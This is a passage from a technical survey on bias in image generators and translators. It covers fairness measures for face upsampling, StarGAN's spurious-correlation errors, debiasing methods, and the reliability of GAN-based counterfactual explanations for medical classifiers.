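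Posterior sampling also did fairly well with glasses. Jalal and colleagues shrank 500 FFHQ faces by a factor of 32 and sharpened them with a different generator, a forerunner of today's diffusion models. Glasses disappeared from 13 of the 89 faces that had them and appeared on 10 of the 411 that didn't. These numbers aren't directly comparable with pSp's, because glasses were more than three times as common in this sample as in CelebA-HQ.

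### Competing definitions of fairness

What counts as a fair result depends on the definition. Jalal and colleagues compare several, including these three:

- Representation demographic parity requires every group to have the same chance of coming out as itself.
- Proportional representation requires each group to have the same share of the outputs as of the true images.
- Conditional proportional representation requires the shares to match for each blurred input separately.

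The first two conflict whenever one group is a majority and can't always be told apart from the others in the blurred images. With 125 cats and 500 dogs, the shares stay unchanged only if as many cats become dogs as dogs become cats. Sixty errors each way would affect 48% of the cats but only 12% of the dogs. The two rates can be equal only if there are no errors.

Whether error rates are equal also depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose a method keeps 80% of white people white and 80% of Asian people Asian. If it sometimes turns South Asian people into East Asian people, it must keep fewer than 80% of people, on average, in those two narrower groups. The method is then fair if Asian people count as one group, but unfair if they are split into two. Jalal and colleagues proved that posterior sampling is the only method that satisfies conditional proportional representation for every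 possible grouping, so no one has to choose the groups.

This guarantee holds only if the model's distribution matches that of the people who use it. A model trained mostly on white faces will sample mostly white faces from an ambiguous input, however diverse its users are. Even then, error rates are still higher for minorities, as they were for the cats. Jalal and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with the view that historically oppressed groups deserve particular attention. Their alternative is to reweight the groups before sampling, giving each of two groups a weight of one half. Tanjim and colleagues' balanced batches probably have a similar effect on an encoder. That would explain the result for baldness in sketches, because an encoder trained on batches in which half the people are bald will draw more bald people when a sketch is ambiguous, including some who should have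 hair.

### Benchmarks of face upsampling

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, trained five methods on two sets of faces. One was the FairFace training set, about 87,000 images spread fairly evenly over seven racial groups. The other, named UnfairFace, was a subset of about 20,000 images, more than 80% of white faces. They enlarged 1,400 test faces, 200 from each group, from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128 pixels and used a classifier to check whether the race label changed.

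| Method | Race label changed, UnfairFace | Race label changed, FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | 56% | 37% |
| pSp with Tanjim and colleagues' remedy | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM (a diffusion model) | 68% | 36% |

The remedy helped, but plain pSp trained on balanced data did better than treated pSp trained on biased data. The remedy's task was harder here than with glasses for two reasons. The StyleGAN2 had also trained on the biased faces, so a better encoder could not fully compensate. The other reason is that only about ten photographs in UnfairFace (0.05%) show Southeast Asian faces, too few to learn much from however often training repeats them. FairFace's advantage may also come partly from having more than four times as many images.

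Posterior sampling hardly changed between the two datasets, though its images were blurrier. DDRM changed the most, from the most unequal error rates to nearly equal ones. Even with FairFace, all five methods failed a statistical test for equal treatment of the seven groups.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues also averaged the faces in each group and shrank the results to 4 × 4 pixels, which should leave almost no evidence of race. When PULSE was trained on UnfairFace, about 97% of its outputs for these inputs were white, a figure inferred from the reported distance from an even split. When it was trained on FairFace, none were white, and almost all were Southeast Asian or Latino. The outputs were lopsided even after training on balanced data, which is further evidence that the dataset is not the only cause.

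Counting race labels misses some kinds of unfairness. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, give the example of a method that returns varied, realistic cats for blurred cats but the same dog for every blurred dog. Each animal keeps its species, so the method passes Jalal and colleagues' tests. Ohayon and colleagues instead measure the distance between the distributions of a group's real and restored images, and call a method fair if that distance is the same for all groups.

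Ohayon and colleagues applied this measure to eleven face restoration methods, including GANs and diffusion models. Young non-Asian people got the best results overall. With most methods, about as many older Asian people as older non-Asian people kept both their age and their ethnicity after restoration, but the Asian group did worse on the new measure. The researchers had made the test faces with a text-guided image translator, which produced Asian, non-Asian, young and old versions of CelebA-HQ photographs, so any stereotypes in that translator could have affected the comparison.

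Image compression poses a similar problem, since a decoder must rebuild a face from very little data. Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine neural compression models and found racial bias in all of them. Yet for the model they plot, two standard measures of image error were nearly identical across races. The diffusion models severely lightened African faces, while the one GAN-based model did not show this bias in skin type. Racially balanced training data reduced the bias only in some cases. Human annotators confirmed that some faces really had changed, but part of the measured bias came from the classifiers, whose error rates on blurred images differed by skin colour.

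## Digits and faces: translators that change the wrong feature

Suppose an image translator is trained on photographs in which nearly all the old people are men. When asked to make a young woman look old, it may give her a man's face and leave her age much as it was. Jung, Shim and colleagues (2023) found in *Fighting Fire with Fire* that StarGAN makes this kind of mistake when it is trained on datasets in which each class nearly always comes with the same irrelevant feature. When they asked it to change the class, it changed the irrelevant feature.

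pSp dropped glasses and hats because few training faces had them. StarGAN's mistake can occur even when every class and every feature is equally common, because it comes from the link between them.

| Dataset | Class | Feature that usually comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | handwritten digit, 0 to 9 | one of ten colours |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object in a small photograph | one of ten kinds of image damage, such as frost |
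| BFFHQ | young (10 to 29) or old (40 to 59) | gender: the young are mostly women, the old mostly men |

Researchers call an image that breaks the pattern, such as a blue 0 in a set of mostly red 0s, a conflicting image. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes versions of these datasets in which conflicting images make up 0.5% to 5% of the two artificial sets and 0.5% of BFFHQ. BFFHQ has 19,200 training photographs, selected from FFHQ, so about 96 of them show young men or old women.

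### What the domain classifier rewards

Besides its real-or-fake output, StarGAN's discriminator has a domain classifier, $D_{cls}$, which learns from real images $x$ and their true labels $c'$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}^{r}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{x,c'}\big[-\log D_{cls}(c' \mid x)\big]$$

The generator then has to make the same classifier recognise the requested class $c$ in the translated image:

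$$\mathcal{L}^{f}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\big[-\log D_{cls}(c \mid G(x,c))\big]$$

Neither formula specifies which feature defines a class. In one version of Colored MNIST, 99.5% of 0s are red, 99.5% of 1s are green, and so on, with the exceptions spread evenly over the other nine colours. A classifier that uses only colour would have an average loss $\mathcal{L}^{r}_{cls}$ of about 0.04, which is 98% lower than the 2.30 for guessing at random. Colour is also easier for a network to learn than shape, so the classifier will probably learn it first, and after that, learning shape would reduce the loss only slightly.

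Now the engineer gives StarGAN a red 0 and asks for a 1. The colour-only classifier would judge the possible outputs as follows.

| Output | Probability of "1" | Generator's loss $\mathcal{L}^{f}_{cls}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red 0 (no change) | 0.0006 | 7.5 |
| Red 1 (only the shape changes) | 0.0006 | 7.5 |
| Green 0 (only the colour changes) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Green 1 (both change) | 0.995 | 0.005 |

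The engineer wanted a red 1, but the classifier scores it no higher than the unchanged image. Recolouring the 0 is enough to get the full score, and changing its shape as well does not raise the score further.

The reconstruction loss favours the green 0 over the green 1. To recover the original from a green 0, StarGAN only has to make it red again. A green 1 no longer visibly shows how the original 0 was written, so the generator would have to hide that information in the image, as CycleGAN did in its maps. Choi and colleagues gave the reconstruction loss a weight of 10 in all their experiments with the original StarGAN, while Jung and colleagues used 500 on Colored MNIST. The higher weight penalises changes of shape more heavily, so their result may overstate StarGAN's tendency to change colour rather than shape at its usual settings.

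The real-or-fake output should have the opposite effect. If the translator only recoloured digits, and the requested digit were random, about 90% of its outputs would have a mismatched colour, compared with 0.5% of the training images. By the formula for the best possible discriminator, a mismatched image should score about 0.006, so the real-or-fake loss should strongly favour drawing a green 1 instead. The digits kept their shapes anyway, so this loss must have been too weak to outweigh the other two.

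### Scoring the outputs with unbiased classifiers

A classifier trained on the lopsided data would have missed the mistake, labelling the green 0 as a 1 and counting the translation as a success. Jung and colleagues therefore trained two more classifiers on unbiased data, in which colour and digit were unrelated. The signal classifier recognises the digit in any colour, and the bias classifier recognises the colour on any digit. Their scores on the translated images give a signal loss and a bias loss.

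When the red 0 came out as a green 0, the bias classifier labelled it green, the usual colour of a 1, while the signal classifier still labelled it a 0. On Colored MNIST the two losses separated clearly, and the outputs took on the colour of the requested digit but not its shape. The losses separated less clearly on BFFHQ, where the signal is age and the bias is gender.

The weaker result on faces is unsurprising. A digit's colour and shape are independent, but a beard, a hairline or smooth skin is a clue to both age and gender, so an edit to either attribute will often alter the other. Gender is also a subtler feature than colour, which makes the domain classifier more likely to use signs of age as well.

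### How the discriminator's design matters

The mistake does not occur in every translator. *StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019) uses a multi-task discriminator, with a separate real-or-fake output for each class, instead of a domain classifier. In an appendix, Jung and colleagues report that the mistake appeared in this model after they replaced the discriminator with a domain classifier.

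A domain classifier only has to distinguish 1s from other digits, and it can do that by colour alone. In the multi-task design, the output for 1s compares translated images only with real 1s. No real 1 is shaped like a 0, so a green 0 still looks fake.

StarGAN v2 is still biased. Almost all the real 1s are green, so the discriminator is also likely to classify a red 1 as fake, and the generator does better by producing a green one. The generator changes the digit as requested but also changes the colour. A perfectly trained version would make 99.5% of its 1s green, exactly reproducing the training set's correlation. Neither design is suitable for someone who wants to change only the class and keep the rest of the image the same.

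Tests of StarGAN v2's components provide similar evidence. Choi, Uh and colleagues trained several versions on celebrity photographs sorted into men and women. In the example they show, the original StarGAN only added make-up to the input face. The version with a multi-task discriminator could also change the face's overall structure. Make-up is an easy way to tell the two sets of photographs apart, so adding it may well have been enough for a domain classifier to assign the image to the target set. However, this is a single example, and the researchers were testing image quality, not spurious correlations.

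Theoretical work on GANs that start from noise also attributes errors to the added classifier. StarGAN took its domain classifier from AC-GAN, an earlier model that generates images of a requested class. *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (2022) gives two examples in which an AC-GAN provably learns the wrong distribution. The real-or-fake loss favours the true distribution, but the classifier loss favours images that are easy to classify, so the generator can lower its total loss by giving up some realism. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) adds that the classifier loss can leave too little variety within each class even when the images as a whole match the training set.

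*Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention* (2022) reports a related pattern in GANs that generate faces with a requested hair colour. Blond men, who are rare in the data, had higher losses under a biased classifier than blond people in general. 80% of blond men had a higher loss than about 70% of all blond people. The classifier's error rate on a kind of image was strongly correlated with how often the GAN generated that kind. The proposed remedy is to make the GAN generate more of the images that the classifier gets wrong.

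Even without a domain classifier, CycleGAN can change a feature that merely accompanies the intended one.

### Training a fairer classifier with the biased translator

Jung and colleagues made use of a translator that changes only the wrong feature. A classifier trained on red 0s and green 1s will learn to tell them apart by colour. But if StarGAN turns each red 0 into a green, a blue and a yellow 0, all still labelled 0, colour no longer predicts the label. Their method trains the classifier with a contrastive loss, which pulls together its internal codes for differently coloured versions of the same image. The method doesn't require anyone to specify the irrelevant feature in advance.

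Earlier methods usually needed some conflicting images to start from. *BiaSwap* (Kim, Lee and Choo, 2021) trained a deliberately biased classifier, used its mistakes to find the conflicting images, and had a translator copy the irrelevant feature from those images onto ordinary ones. If the training set has no blue or green 0s, there are no conflicting images for this method to find.

Repeating the few conflicting images more often is a weaker remedy. Lee and colleagues showed this by varying the share of conflicting images both in the dataset and in each training batch.

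| Conflicting images in dataset | Conflicting images in each batch | Accuracy, Colored MNIST | Accuracy, Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

On both datasets, a varied set of conflicting images shown rarely worked better than a small set shown constantly. A network can memorise a small set, but it can't learn from it the many ways people write a 0. A translator that recolours every training image provides that variety.

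With no conflicting images at all, Jung and colleagues' method raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 12.5% to 96.2%. The starting figure is close to the 10% that a classifier would get by reading only the colour, if the test digits had random colours. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 16.1% to 28.4%. (Another table in the paper gives 31.2%.)

Corrupted CIFAR-10 is hard for any method, which explains part of the difference. Lee and colleagues reached only 47% even with plenty of conflicting images. The irrelevant feature is also harder to translate. Changing a digit's colour leaves its shape intact, but blur destroys detail, so a translator that turns a blurred car into a frosted one has to invent what the blur removed. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) reports trouble with the same dataset using a diffusion model,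 and suggests that blur, frost and JPEG compression are difficult for such a model to capture. The same method did produce the rare combinations in a set of cat and dog images, where the irrelevant feature was how light the fur was.

The success on Colored MNIST depends on the assumption that whatever the translator changes most readily is irrelevant to the label. The data can't confirm this, because when every 1 is green, the label could mean either the shape or the colour. If someone had built the same dataset to teach a network colours, StarGAN would still have changed the colours, and the contrastive loss would have trained the classifier to ignore the feature it needed.

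### Diffusion models with the same shortcut

Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency in diffusion models and used it differently. *Diffusing DeBias* describes Jung and colleagues' work as the closest to its own. The researchers trained diffusion models on biased datasets and generated 1,000 images of each class, most of which should show the usual pairing, such as young women and old men. They trained a classifier on these synthetic images alone. Real photographs that this classifier gets wrong probably conflict with the pattern, so the researchers can give them more weight when training a second classifier.

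The shortcut has opposite effects in the two methods. A diffusion model given noise and the label "1" draws a green 1, which follows the pattern, whereas StarGAN turns a red 0 into a green 0, which breaks it. Jung and colleagues could therefore train a classifier directly on the translations. Ciranni and colleagues use the generated images only to detect the bias, so their approach still needs some conflicting photographs in the real training set.

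The translator looks weaker in Ciranni and colleagues' comparison than in the results on digits. The table gives accuracy on BFFHQ's conflicting test images, where guessing would score 50%, and on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. Learning from Failure is an older method that gives more weight to images that are difficult for a biased classifier.

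| Method | BFFHQ, conflicting images | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.1% | 62.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 63.0% | 78.0% |
| Learning from Failure + Jung and colleagues' method | 62.2% | 84.8% |
| Ciranni and colleagues, better of two versions | 74.7% | 91.6% |

Adding the translator helped with birds but not with faces, possibly because the signal and bias losses were less clearly separated on BFFHQ, the face dataset. If StarGAN makes a young woman look like an older man but the image keeps the label "young", the classifier learns from a mislabelled example.

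Ciranni and colleagues' approach doesn't require the diffusion model to amplify bias, although their paper emphasises amplification. A model that copied BFFHQ's proportions faithfully would still produce only about five conflicting images in every 1,000. Diffusion models also don't always amplify bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, a model was trained on digits, 90% of which had the expected background colour. The share of its output with that colour was below 90% when it used few denoising steps and above 90% when it used many.

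The sampler in that experiment can add fresh noise while it removes the old, and the timing of this extra noise also mattered. It increased the bias in the middle of the process, which the paper suggests is when the model determines the irrelevant feature. It made little difference near the beginning, when the image was almost pure noise, or near the end, when the image was almost finished.

### Telling an editor what to change

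*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier methods, including Jung and colleagues', for producing images that "are often unrealistic and retain substantial bias". It argues that most of these methods never identify the irrelevant feature. The *BiasEdit* system uses a vision-language model to list keywords for every training image, then picks the keyword that gives the most information about each class. For BFFHQ it picked "woman" for the young and "man" for the old. The system then gives a text-guided image editor an explicit instruction, such as to turn a young woman into a young man and leave everything else unchanged.

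They tested this on training sets with no conflicting images. Each figure below is the average of two accuracies, one on ordinary test images and one on conflicting test images, so a classifier that relied entirely on the irrelevant feature would score about 50%.

| Images added to the training set | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 68.6% | 58.4% |
| Edits to the irrelevant feature | 94.4% | 78.9% | 66.9% |
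| Edits to the class | 63.1% | 75.5% | 72.0% |
| Both kinds of edit | 94.0% | 80.7% | 74.9% |
| New images generated from edited captions | 69.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

Editing images worked much better than generating new ones from a description. The BFFHQ classifier performed worse with the generated images than with no added images. Seo and colleagues attribute this to details, such as pose and camera angle, that a caption doesn't record. On Colored MNIST, instructions to change the colour helped far more than instructions to change the digit. Colours may have been easier for the editor to change than shapes, as they were for StarGAN, but accuracy figures don't measure whether it carried out either instruction correctly. On Waterbirds, editing the bird helped more than editing the background.

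Seo and colleagues compared their system with eight others, but not with Jung and colleagues', so their criticism of it remains untested. On Colored MNIST, naming the feature gave no apparent advantage. For a test set with random colours, Seo and colleagues' accuracies of 96.6% on ordinary images and 91.3% on conflicting ones would average about 92%. Jung and colleagues reported 96.2%, though the two groups' training set-ups may differ. Faces are the harder test, and there the doubt about StarGAN also applies to the editor, since one trained on photographs in which most of the men are old may add wrinkles when it changes a woman into a man. Signal and bias classifiers trained on balanced photographs could be used to check for that.

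## Explaining a medical classifier with a GAN that has a bias of its own

A GAN's mistakes are hard to spot when a translated image serves as a counterfactual explanation, because the viewer doesn't know in advance which features the classifier uses. Suppose a GAN turns a healthy chest X-ray into one that a classifier labels "sick", and the new image has cloudier lungs and a pacemaker. The GAN may have added the pacemaker because the classifier uses it as a sign of disease. But if many sick patients in the GAN's training set had pacemakers, the GAN could have added one for that reason alone, even if pacemakers don't affect the classifier's output.

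Classifiers do learn such shortcuts. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, Fathi and colleagues, 2023) cites a COVID-19 detector that relied on medical devices and lettering in chest X-rays. A useful explanation would reveal this flaw without wrongly attributing it to a sound detector.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that this ambiguity affects explainers that depend on a separately trained generative model. A change in the image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how such images look, or artefacts of the optimisation. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes plausible counterfactuals, which are consistent with the data, from faithful ones, which are consistent with what the classifier has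 learned about the data. A GAN's discriminator rewards only plausibility, and the pacemaker makes the image more plausible whether or not the classifier uses it.

### Four combinations, two pictures

The table shows what happens when a GAN changes a healthy patient's X-ray to look like a sick patient's. A biased classifier treats a medical device as a sign of disease, and a biased generator adds the device because sick patients in its training set often had one.

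| Classifier | Generator | Change in the image | Viewer's likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | Cloudier lungs and a device | The classifier uses the device (right) |
| Unbiased | Biased | Cloudier lungs and a device | The classifier uses the device (wrong) |
| Biased | Unbiased | Cloudier lungs only | The classifier uses only the lungs (wrong) |
| Unbiased | Unbiased | Cloudier lungs only | The classifier uses only the lungs (right) |

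The four combinations produce only two kinds of picture, so a viewer can't tell from the picture which combination produced it. Even when both models are biased, the viewer is right partly by luck, because the device would have appeared even if the classifier were unbiased.

A false alarm may lead a hospital to retrain or reject a good classifier. A missed shortcut is more dangerous, because the hospital may use the classifier, which may then fail to detect disease in patients who have no device. Failed counterfactuals are sometimes a clue to a missed shortcut, because if the classifier relies heavily on the device, clouding the lungs may not be enough to change its answer. This clue helps only if someone counts the failures instead of discarding them.

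### Inserting the device alone

Suppose 90% of the sick X-rays and 10% of the healthy ones show a device, and the classifier uses only the lungs. If a CycleGAN clouded the lungs in the healthy X-rays but left devices unchanged, only 10% of its "sick" images would show a device. The discriminator would then use a device as evidence that an image is real, as with glasses in the earlier example. To match the sick set, the generator would have to add a device to at least 80 of every 100 healthy X-rays, regardless of what the classifier uses.

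One can test whether the classifier uses the device by adding the device to the original scan and changing nothing else. The scores below are invented to show what this test would reveal about two classifiers.

| Image | Score for "sick", classifier that ignores the device | Score for "sick", classifier that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Original healthy scan | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Device added | 0.02 | 0.60 |
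| Lungs clouded | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Both classifiers give the full counterfactual a high score, and only the single changes distinguish them. Adding the device to the clouded scan is also useful, because a classifier might use devices only when the lungs already look suspicious. It is better to compare the classifier's raw scores (logits) for this test, because probabilities close to 1 can hide the effect. If the device raises the logit from 4.6 to 6.6, the probability rises only from 0.990 to 0.999.

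It is difficult to add a device to an X-ray without changing anything else. A second GAN might also cloud the lungs. Pasting in a device from another X-ray avoids that, but the classifier may react to the edges of the patch, so a careful test would also paste in a patch of ordinary tissue for comparison. Researchers have inserted artefacts into skin photographs for similar tests.

### Adding the classifier to the loss

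If $C(\cdot)$ gives the classifier's probabilities for classes $X$ and $Y$, the term that Mertes and colleagues added to CycleGAN's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{counter} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|C(G(x)) - (0,1)\|_2^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|C(F(y)) - (1,0)\|_2^2\big]$$

Mertes and colleagues used a loss that penalises either generator when the classifier does not assign the translated image to the target class with high confidence. They also used an identity loss, which discourages changes to images already in the target class.

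They tested the method, GANterfactual, on a pneumonia classifier with 91.7% accuracy. The table gives the share of test X-rays whose translation changed the classifier's prediction.

| Original label | Ordinary CycleGAN | With the classifier term |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34.6% | 99.8% |
| Pneumonia | 42.4% | 87.2% |
| All | 37.8% | 94.7% |

The ordinary CycleGAN was trained on the same X-rays as the classifier, but most of its translations did not change the classifier's prediction. This is good evidence that an image can pass a discriminator without containing the features the classifier uses.

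The extra term does not solve the problem in the example above. If the device doesn't affect the classifier's output, $\mathcal{L}_{counter}$ is the same with or without it, while the discriminator still rewards adding it. The cycle loss allows the addition as long as the return network can remove the device, and the identity loss doesn't apply when a healthy scan is translated into a sick one. GANterfactual therefore ensures that the image changes enough to alter the classifier's output, but the image may contain other changes too.

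It makes missed shortcuts less likely. If the classifier relies on devices and the generator leaves them out, the term pushes the generator to add them. But once clouding the lungs has made the classifier certain, the term no longer does this, so a shortcut that is only one of several cues may still go unseen.

Mertes and colleagues also ran a user study with 118 people, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. Each participant saw either counterfactuals or one of two kinds of saliency map, LIME or LRP, and predicted the classifier's answers for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified. People who saw counterfactuals predicted far better than those who saw either kind of map, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They were also more satisfied with the explanations and gave better descriptions of how the classifier worked. They trusted the classifier more than the LRP group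 did, but their trust did not differ significantly from the LIME group's.

Part of the advantage in prediction may come from how the task worked. A counterfactual shows the opposite of the classifier's answer, so a participant who sees the lungs become clearer can infer that the answer was "pneumonia" without knowing what the classifier relies on. The written descriptions avoid this problem, but Mertes and colleagues marked a description as correct if it mentioned cloudiness, because cloudiness defines the pneumonia class in the dataset. They had not separately established that this classifier used it. The study shows that people find such images clear and persuasive, and a biased generator's images could be just as persuasive.

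### Changing one attribute at a time

StylEx, which Google researchers introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), uses the classifier both to train the generator and to choose which changes to show. It trains a StyleGAN2 and an encoder together to rebuild an image $x$ as $x'$. The generator also receives the classifier's output for $x$, and a further loss, $D_{KL}[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)]$, penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for $x$ and $x'$.

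A search then looks for the style coordinates that matter to the classifier. (A style coordinate is a single number in StyleGAN's style vectors.)

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to the target class.
2. Raise and lower each coordinate separately in every image, and record how much the classifier's logit for the target class changes.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
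4. Set aside the images that this change explains, and repeat with the rest.

The next table gives the share of 1,000 images whose label changed when StylEx altered up to ten of the coordinates it had found. The middle column comes from the same search on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
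| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal swelling | 0.0% | 100% |

Involving the classifier in training made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas. The generator trained without the classifier learned to draw only healthy retinas. In this extreme form of the missed shortcut, searching the generator could not have revealed which signs of disease the classifier used.

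StylEx also prevents many false alarms, since its search amounts to an insertion test. If a coordinate adds only a device, and the classifier ignores devices, the logit won't change and the search won't select that coordinate. But the search can't separate two features that one coordinate controls. If nearly all the sick patients in the training set have devices, a single coordinate might well both add a device and cloud the lungs. The classifier would react to the clouding, but a viewer might notice only the device.

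The paper's user study doesn't rule this out. Participants saw animations of two coordinates and correctly matched them to examples 92% to 98% of the time, which shows that people can recognise the main change but not whether anything else changed with it. Everyone who described the top coordinate for the age classifier used the word "glasses". The classifier may treat glasses as a sign of age, or the same coordinate may also slightly alter the skin. Testing the classifier on photographs with only glasses added would show whether it responds to the glasses themselves.

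### Filtering the images and swapping regions

Some researchers deliberately leave the classifier out. Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that a classifier needs only the most telling signs of a disease, but a diagnosis should consider all of them. They use a CycleGAN to turn a sick scan into a healthy one and treat the difference as the explanation. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) also generates counterfactuals for three medical datasets without a classifier. Like any CycleGAN trained without the classifier, these methods show differences in the data but cannot show which of them a particular classifier uses.

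Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, translated images with a CycleGAN of this kind, then kept only those that the classifier gave a target-class score of at least 0.8. This filter removes failed translations but not the generator's bias. In the X-ray example, an image with clouded lungs and an irrelevant device would pass.

Their second step is more helpful. They copy part of the real image $x_R$ back into the counterfactual $x_C$ to make a hybrid $x_H$, and look for the smallest region $m$ that restores the classifier's original answer $i$:

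$$m_{min} = \arg\min_m \; |m| - \big(f(x_H)_i - f(x_C)_i\big)$$

Here $|m|$ is the size of the region and $f(\cdot)_i$ is the classifier's score for the original class. If the classifier ignores devices, restoring the part of a healthy X-ray where the GAN had drawn one would not change this score, so the search should leave that region out. Restoring the clear lungs would change the score.

One of their datasets contains electron microscope images of connections between nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain. A network can use these images to identify which chemical messenger a connection releases, but human experts can't. An outside test is therefore necessary, because nobody can judge by eye whether a change is relevant.

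Eckstein and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 by how quickly the classifier's original answer returned as the copied region grew. On the fly images, the best version of their method scored 0.79, choosing regions by how much the GAN had changed them scored 0.63, and choosing at random scored 0.41. So the GAN's largest changes were often not the ones that affected the classifier's answer most. On handwritten digits, their method and choosing by amount of change both scored 0.84.

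Swapping regions can't separate a device from cloudiness directly behind it, and it helps little with a change that covers the whole image, such as brightness. Eckstein and colleagues also warn that keeping only successful translations may bias the sample, and that mode collapse may hide features the classifier uses by keeping the CycleGAN from drawing them.

### Kumar and colleagues' two classifiers

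Kumar and colleagues trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another to avoid shortcuts, then used the same method to explain both, training a CycleGAN for each. They froze each classifier after training it and used it to supervise the generators.

The researchers used two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, a pneumonia dataset, they drew a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels at the centre of most of the pneumonia images and a few of the healthy ones. The second came from CheXpert, a public collection, and included X-rays showing real medical devices. From it they selected patients who were healthy or had pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

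| | Black dot | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Sick images with the artefact | 5,413 of 6,939 (78%) | 2,600 of 2,860 (91%) |
| Healthy images with the artefact | 883 of 8,851 (10%) | 350 of 3,806 (9%) |
| Accuracy from the artefact alone | 85% | 91% |

According to the paper's text, 90% of the sick images have a dot, but its counts give 78%. The last row, calculated from those counts, shows why a classifier might learn the shortcut. A classifier that looked only for the dot would be right about most patients, although it would misclassify every sick patient without one.

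Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. The alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), divides the images into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

The four groups are sick and healthy patients with and without the artefact, a dot. A classifier that relied on the dot would have a high loss on sick patients without it, so it could not do well by this standard. As with Tanjim and colleagues' remedy for lost glasses, someone has to know about the dot and label it first.

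To measure reliance on the shortcut, Kumar and colleagues trained a separate network $d$ to detect the artefact, and compared its output before and after translation:

$$\text{SCLS} = |d(x) - d(x_{cf})|$$

The Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS) is near 1 if the artefact appears or disappears and near 0 if it stays unchanged.

| Measure | Dot, ordinary | Dot, group DRO | Devices, ordinary | Devices, group DRO |
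|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the classifier's score | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Similarity to the original (SSIM, out of 100) | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| SCLS | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The usual measures gave nearly the same results for explanations of the ordinary classifiers and the group DRO classifiers. In both cases, the counterfactuals changed the classifier's answer and stayed close to the original image. SCLS differed greatly, and the example images fit this difference. Counterfactuals for the ordinary classifiers removed a dot or a device and left the lungs mostly unchanged, while those for the group DRO classifiers changed the lungs and kept the artefact.

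The high scores alone would not be convincing evidence that the classifier uses a shortcut. SCLS measures what changed in the generated image, although Kumar and colleagues present it as a measure of the classifier. A CycleGAN with no classifier attached would have to remove the dot from at least 68% of the sick images to match the healthy set (78% minus 10%), and add it to at least 68% of the healthy images to match the sick set. With a perfect detector, that would give an SCLS of at least 0.68. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.82 for the devices. The 0.80 and 0.76 in the table are close to what a biased generator could produce with a classifier that had no shortcut.

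The comparison between classifiers makes the evidence much stronger. Both generators had the same training images, and only the classifier supervising them differed. If the generator's own bias had made the dot disappear, it should have disappeared with both classifiers. But it disappeared mainly with the ordinary classifier, and the devices followed the same pattern, so the classifier probably caused most of the difference. Classification accuracy, which doesn't depend on a generator, also suggests that the ordinary classifiers relied on the artefact. The group DRO classifiers were more accurate on sick patients without it and healthy patients with it.

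It is less clear why the generator did not change the dot when the group DRO classifier supervised it. Its discriminators were trained on the same imbalanced sets and should have rewarded a change. Perhaps the cycle loss and the generator's tendency to copy its input outweighed that reward. A CycleGAN trained without any classifier would have shown how strong the generator's own bias was, but Kumar and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report inserting only the dot, which would have been easy because they had drawn it themselves.

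The remaining scores of 0.12 and 0.22 are therefore hard to interpret. They could reflect some reliance on the artefact, a bias in the generator, or errors by the detector. The dot detector ranked images perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 1, but the device detector reached only 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. If the device detector had partly learned to recognise devices by the disease that usually accompanies them, removing the disease would raise the SCLS even when the device stayed in place.

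### Diffusion-based explainers

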